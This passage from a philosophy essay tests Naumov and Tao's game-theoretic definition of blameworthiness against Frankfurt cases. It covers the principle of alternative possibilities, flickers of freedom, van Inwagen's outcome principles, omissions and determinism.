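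In *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, Storrs-Fox (2025) takes a similar view of the cases used to support the principle. In one of them, Krishani cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian because somebody has slipped a drug into her coffee that slows her reactions. She seems blameless, apparently because she could not have done otherwise. In Storrs-Fox's variant, the drug leaves her able to avoid the pedestrian but makes this ability slightly less reliable, and on this occasion it fails. She still seems blameless, although she could have done otherwise. He concludes that the drug's having "impelled" her to act as she did, rather than her inability, excuses her in both versions. This does not refute the principle, as he acknowledges, but it removes a reason for believing it.

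Under Naumov and Tao's definition, Krishani is not blameworthy in either version, because blame requires a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome and Krishani had none. But for the same reason, a lifeguard who stays in his chair is not blameworthy either, even if he could almost certainly have reached the swimmer.

Frankfurt proposes replacing the principle with the claim that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. The word "only" keeps the new principle from excusing people who had no alternative but also did what they really wanted to do, since they may well be responsible. Naumov and Tao's formal language cannot express this principle, because it concerns why somebody acted and their games contain no motives.

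### How Black knows

Black has to predict what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed an objection from this detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their objection as a dilemma.

- Suppose the sign, or whatever causes it, determines Jones's decision. Many defenders of the principle think that nobody is responsible for a decision that prior causes determined, so they will not agree that Jones is responsible.
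- Suppose instead that the sign leaves his decision open. Then Jones could still have decided to spare Smith after the sign appeared, and so he had an alternative.

On either supposition, the story does not describe a person who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer answers the first part by arguing that even if Jones is not responsible when prior causes determine his decision, Black is not the reason, since Black only watches. So Jones is not excused by the thing that removes his alternatives. Fischer's conclusion is more modest than Frankfurt's. He denies that a lack of alternatives excuses people, but he does not give an example of someone who is plainly responsible despite having no alternatives.

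Other philosophers have tried to construct cases in which nothing determines the decision. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might still go ahead. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him evade the tax if such a reason occurs to him. None does, and he decides to evade the tax while the device stays idle. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment, so nothing determined his decision in advance. Yet he could not have decided to pay, because the moral reason he needed would have set off the device.

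David Hunt's version doesn't use a sign. Something has blocked every neural pathway in Jones's brain that could lead to a different decision, but the process that leads to his actual decision never runs into the blocks. Critics object that a brain with only one open pathway is hard to distinguish from one in which prior causes determine the decision. Pereboom's example is less exposed to this objection because Joe's thoughts could have taken another course. But this also means that Joe had an alternative, even if it was only a moral thought that would have triggered the device.

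### Alternatives that may be too small

Jones also had an alternative, because Black could have made him shoot Smith but could not have made him do so *on his own*. The philosopher Naylor used this point in 1984 to defend the principle, arguing that Jones is responsible for shooting Smith on his own and could have avoided doing that.

Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If Jones had begun to decide differently, Black would have taken control of him before he could choose anything. It is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible for what he did without Black's interference.

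Defenders have two replies. The first is that the flicker matters as evidence that nothing determined Jones's actual choice. This concedes a lot, because responsibility would then depend on the absence of determining causes rather than on anything Jones was able to do. The second is that Jones would at least have refrained from the choice he actually made, and that refraining is a kind of doing. This is more plausible if he would have resisted Black than if he would have done nothing more than twitch.

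Some philosophers defend the principle by weakening it to require only a general ability to do otherwise. A man stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car, still has the general ability to drive. Jones likewise kept his general ability to leave people unharmed, since Black never touched him, so the weaker principle survives Frankfurt's example. But this defense does not help Naumov and Tao, whose definition requires an action that would have prevented the outcome on that occasion.

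Frankfurt cases cannot be dismissed as science fiction. Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner, Sally, in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and her instructor lets her, but he would have turned the car to the right if she had steered anywhere else. This case can be modeled as an ordinary game between two players, each with a steering wheel.

### Responsibility for what happens

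Frankfurt's principle is about what people do, whereas Naumov and Tao apply blame to any statement, including one about an outcome, such as "Smith died". Peter van Inwagen has defended principles about outcomes since 1978. Fischer (1998) discusses two of them in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*. Under what Fischer calls the principle of possible prevention, people are responsible for a fact only if they were once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. Under the "no-matter-what principle", people are not responsible for a fact that would have held whatever free choices they had made.

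These principles are closer to the formal definition than Frankfurt's is. The word "once" corresponds to the condition, for games where agents move in turn, that the agent had a strategy at some point on the path. But van Inwagen does not require that the agent could have guaranteed prevention. When Ann alone opens her gate in the one-gate game, keeping it shut would have kept the valley dry. His principles therefore allow blaming her, while Naumov and Tao's definition does not.

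Van Inwagen thinks that Frankfurt cases do not refute his principles. In his example, Gunnar shoots and kills Ridley, and a man called Cosser would have restored Gunnar's intention to shoot if Gunnar had changed his mind. Van Inwagen can accept that Gunnar is responsible for what he did and still deny that he is responsible for the fact that Ridley is dead, since Ridley would have died anyway.

Whether Gunnar could have prevented Ridley's death depends on what "death" means. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, distinguish a particular consequence, which would have been a different consequence had its causes differed, from a universal one, which can come about in several ways. Gunnar could have prevented the particular death that his own decision caused, but not the universal consequence that Ridley died. A statement in a game describes a universal consequence because it can be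 true on several plays, regardless of how the consequence came about.

Fischer argues that people can be responsible even for universal consequences they could not prevent. His example is another pair of assassins, Sam and Jack, who independently shoot the mayor at the same moment, each fatally. Their situations are the same, so if Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor was shot, neither is Jack. Fischer finds it highly implausible that nobody is responsible, so he concludes that both are. He then argues that if Sam is responsible when two processes lead to the death, he is certainly responsible when he alone shoots and Jack is a backup.

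A supporter of the formal definition can reply that Sam and Jack are blameable as a pair. But blaming two strangers for what they could have prevented together is a poor substitute for individual blame, so Fischer's argument is at least as strong against Naumov and Tao as against van Inwagen.

Fischer thinks that inevitability sometimes excuses. In a case of van Inwagen's, a man has to take a serum up-river to a village with the plague, but he gets drunk and misses the only boat. Soon after it leaves, the boat hits a rock and sinks. Both philosophers agree that he is not responsible for the fact that the villagers died, since the serum would never have reached them. In Fischer's version, the boat arrives safely, but somebody would have made the man get drunk if he had been about to stay sober. He still could not have delivered the serum, yet Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible.

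Fischer explains the difference by looking at the process that actually led to the deaths and ignoring the unused backup. The villagers would still have died if the man had boarded the boat that sank, but they would have lived if he had boarded the boat that arrived and nobody had interfered. This is a but-for test that holds the backup's inactivity fixed.

In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot stop it, but she can deflect it to a less populous part of the city, and she does. She may be responsible for which district the missile hit, but not for the fact that it hit Washington. An account that implies Jones is to blame for Smith's death must not also imply that Joan is to blame for the attack on the city.

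### An argument from advice

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, offers an argument that does not rely on Frankfurt's principle at all.

1. If something is a person's fault, there is something the person should have done and did not do.
2. If the person should have done it, "You should do it" would have been the right advice.
3. Advice to do something is right only if the person is able to do it.
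4. So if something is a person's fault, the person was at some point able to act otherwise.

Van Inwagen tests the third premise with a Frankfurt case. Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat but accepts an invitation to Camp David, leaving the cat to fend for itself. If Henry had decided to stay, a neurosurgeon called Nellie would have reversed his decision. Van Inwagen thinks "You should stay at home and feed the cat" is not the right advice, because an adviser who knew about Nellie would be recommending something impossible.

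Even if the argument is sound, it does not support the formal definition. It concludes that Henry must have been able to *act* otherwise, not that he must have been able to save the cat. As van Inwagen tells the story, Nellie would step in only after Henry had decided to stay. So Henry was able to decide to keep his promise, which is arguably what he should have done. The argument is therefore compatible with blaming him for the cat's death, which a definition based on the power to prevent that death rules out.

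### Jones and Black as a game

One can test the formal definition directly by turning Frankfurt's story into a game, but the verdict depends on how one does this.

The simplest version is a one-shot game. Jones can shoot or refrain, and Black can force him to shoot or leave him alone. Smith dies if Jones shoots by his own choice or Black forces him to. This game has the same structure as the one-gate game. Neither Jones nor Black can guarantee by himself that Smith lives, so when Jones shoots and Black doesn't intervene, they are blameable only as a pair.

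On the but-for reading, Jones could have prevented the death, given that Black left him alone. But one could equally describe Black's choice as whether to switch on a backup device. In Frankfurt's story he has switched it on, which corresponds to a second open gate, and given that choice, Jones could not have prevented the death. So the but-for verdict depends on whether one holds fixed Black's inactivity, as Fischer does, or Black's plan. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, Jones is not blameworthy either way.

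A tree fits the story better because Black waits to see what Jones does. Suppose Jones moves first and Black moves only if Jones refrains.

| Jones | Black | Smith | Could have prevented this | Saw to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoots | has no move | dies | nobody | Jones |
| refrains | forces him to shoot | dies | Black | Black |
| refrains | leaves him alone | lives | Jones; Black | nobody |

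The first row is Frankfurt's case. Jones could not guarantee Smith's survival, because Black might have forced him to shoot. Black could not guarantee it either, because Jones might shoot first, as he did. So neither is counterfactually responsible for Smith's death. Jones does see to the death in the sense of *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, since he could guarantee the death from the start and his move ruled out Smith's survival. The game tree has the same shape as the tree for the clemency game in which the board moves first, with Jones's shot in place of the board's denial.

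A theory with both kinds of responsibility thus agrees with Frankfurt that Jones is responsible, but only in the sense of seeing to it, which does not require the power to prevent. Jones also has second-order responsibility, because if he had refrained, either Smith would have lived or Black would have been responsible for his death. This is an odd reason to blame Jones, given that he shot Smith.

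The tree differs from Frankfurt's story in allowing Jones to refrain before Black acts. Jones therefore has an alternative action, though not one that would save Smith, whereas Frankfurt meant him to have none. The tree is a counterexample to the claim that blame for a death requires the power to prevent it, but not to the claim that blame for an action requires an alternative action.

Suppose instead that Black moves first, deciding whether to step in when he sees the sign and before Jones has made up his mind. The dilemma about the prior sign is in this respect a dispute about who moves last. If the sign leaves Jones's decision open and Black does not step in, Jones can still save Smith by refraining, so he is counterfactually responsible for the death if he shoots. If the sign determines the decision, Jones has only one move left and therefore no choice to make.

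### A backup without an agent

Frankfurt remarks that a machine, or natural forces with no will or design, could take Black's place. The backup is then part of the rules of the game, and Jones is the only agent. If he refrains from shooting, the machine makes him shoot, so Smith dies on every play and Jones is not blameable for the death. He does not see to it either, since seeing to something requires that it was not inevitable. Replacing Black with a machine that would have done the same thing removes even the responsibility that Jones had in the tree, although he shoots Smith for the same reasons in both versions and neither Black nor the machine intervenes.

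Joan's situation has the same form. She is the only agent, she can deflect the missile or leave it alone, and it hits Washington on both plays. Her game becomes Jones's if her actions are relabeled "shoot" and "refrain", and "the missile hits Washington" is relabeled "Smith dies". So no definition that uses only an agent's options and the plays on which a statement is true can make Jones blameworthy for the death but not Joan for the attack. If those are the right verdicts, blame depends on something that such a game leaves out.

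Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation does not easily separate the two cases, although causation is the obvious candidate for the difference between them. The definition counts Jones's shot as a cause of the death, because Smith would have lived if Jones had refrained and the machine had stayed idle. It also counts Joan's deflection as a cause of the attack on Washington if the model has a separate variable for a hit on each district. One can then hold fixed that the missile did not hit its original target. Without the deflection, it would not have hit the other district either, so the city would have escaped. To get the right result, one has to rule out this comparison, in which a missile in flight hits nothing.

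### Blaming Jones for his own choice

A defender of the principle can reply, as Naylor does, that Jones is still blameable for something. To formalize this reply, let φ be "Smith died" and p be "Jones chose on his own to shoot him". In all of the games above in which Jones can refrain, refraining would have made p false, and so φ ∧ p false too. Jones is therefore blameable for "Smith died and Jones chose on his own to shoot him", even when Smith's death was inevitable.

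The formula makes Jones blameable, but it is too broad. It makes anyone who could have acted differently blameable for the conjunction of their own action with anything else that happened, as with the person who drank tea during an earthquake. Joan is blameable in the same sense for "the missile hit Washington and Joan deflected it".

A standard of duty partly helps. Jones had a duty not to choose to shoot Smith, and the conjunction is false on every play where he does his duty. So he *wrongfully* failed to prevent it, whereas the tea drinker breached no duty. But suppose the tea drinker also told a lie at breakfast. Then the same formula implies that he wrongfully failed to prevent "an earthquake destroyed the city and I told a lie". A breach of duty and a harm are not enough without a connection between them. The formal language's "and" does not express the connection that "by" expresses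 in "Smith's death *by* Jones's own choice". A modeller can add a basic statement that means "Jones's own choice killed Smith", but the definition gives no guidance on which plays make it true.

Fischer's objection to flickers also has a counterpart here. If all that Jones could have done differently was to show an inclination that set off the machine, it is doubtful that this counts as one of his actions. Without it, he has only one action and is not blameable for anything, because a statement that is true on the actual play cannot be false on every play that contains that action. Naylor's reply thus requires the flicker to be something Jones can *do*, which Fischer denies.

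### Failures to act

Naumov and Tao's original example concerns a failure to put a gun away, and Frankfurt cases are less convincing when somebody fails to act. In an example from van Inwagen, Bob sees a robbery from his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to him, every phone in the city is out of order. He seems not to be responsible for failing to call the police, though he may be responsible for not trying. The formal definition gives the same result, since nothing he could do would result in a call.

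Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to act, while responsibility for an action does not require the ability to refrain, but they later withdrew this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that counts against it. Luke, a lifeguard, lets a swimmer drown out of laziness. If he had even considered a rescue, fear would have paralysed him. The fear never arose, and it seems wrong to excuse him because of it.

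The same can happen in Muscoy if a malicious neighbour would have taken the gun out of any hiding place and left it within the children's reach. The grandfather then had no way to guarantee the girl's safety, so under the principle of alternative possibilities he is not blameable for her death. But if he left the gun out through carelessness and the neighbour never had to do anything, most people would blame him as much as they would without the neighbour.

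### What "could" means in a game

In a game, agents could have done otherwise if their list of available actions included another action. Whether they could have prevented an outcome depends on what happens in the plays that contain that action. This account is exact, but it does not specify what must be true of a person for an action to be on the list.

Modelling the situation as a game removes one ambiguity in "could have". Van Inwagen observes that "You could have ended my career" can be a complaint about a careless remark to the press or thanks to someone who passed up a chance for revenge. "Could have" means "might have" in the complaint and "were able to" in the thanks. A game represents the first meaning by a play on which the career ends, and the second by an action that ends it on every play that includes that action.

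The list leaves open whether anyone could have done otherwise if determinism is true. Van Inwagen defines determinism as the thesis that only one future is compatible with the past and the laws of nature. This thesis covers people's choices themselves, whereas determinism in games concerns only what follows from those choices.

A traditional compatibilist takes the list to contain whatever a person would have done if they had chosen to. The grandfather would have hidden the gun if he had chosen to. This can be true even if the past and the laws of nature made it certain that he would not choose to. Hiding the gun therefore stays on his list, and determinism does not threaten the verdict that he is blameable.

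An incompatibilist counts an action as available to a person only if the person could have taken it with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. *Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen 2025) defends a version of this view, on which our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". The branches of a game tree then represent different continuations of one shared history. If determinism is true, there is only one continuation, so the game that correctly describes the world has only one play. In that game, every true statement is necessary, and nobody is blameable for anything or sees to anything.

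Naumov and Tao's axioms hold on both readings because they hold in every game, including games with a single play. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist can therefore accept the whole logic and still disagree about whether any real person is blameworthy under its definition. Logicians can use the definition without first solving the problem of free will, but whoever chooses a game to model a real situation must still settle the hardest part of "could have done otherwise".

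Fischer thinks that determinism may well rule out alternatives but that people can be responsible without them, so his position fits neither reading. Frankfurt cases do not establish his view by themselves, since Black never intervenes, whereas determining causes would operate in everything people do. Fischer acknowledges in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt about alternatives and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist who does not rely on Frankfurt's argument, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that people who start from the common-sense view that responsibility requires alternatives should not let his stories change their minds.

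### Whether ordinary people require alternatives

Whether the common-sense view really requires alternatives is also an empirical question. In two studies reported in *Frankfurt and the folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) presented scenarios to survey participants and examined their judgments of moral responsibility. The answers counted against two popular principles that require some form of alternative possibilities. According to Ota (2021), other studies have also found that people intuitively judge agents in Frankfurt cases responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports mixed results from studies that ask people to assume determinism.

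Such surveys are hard to interpret. People who blame Jones may believe, like Frankfurt, that he had no alternative and is responsible anyway. Or, like Naylor, they may blame him for shooting Smith on his own, which he could have avoided. They may also be judging the shooting and not the death, in which case van Inwagen could agree with them. To distinguish these views, a survey would have to ask separately about the choice, the act and the outcome, and about what participants think Jones could have done.

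Some philosophers deny that intuitive judgments have ever served as evidence in philosophy, which would make the surveys irrelevant. Naumov and Tao cannot easily argue this, because they defend their treatment of groups by appealing to headlines about millennials. If ordinary usage is evidence for blaming a whole generation, it should also be evidence when people blame a man who willingly caused a death he had no power to prevent.
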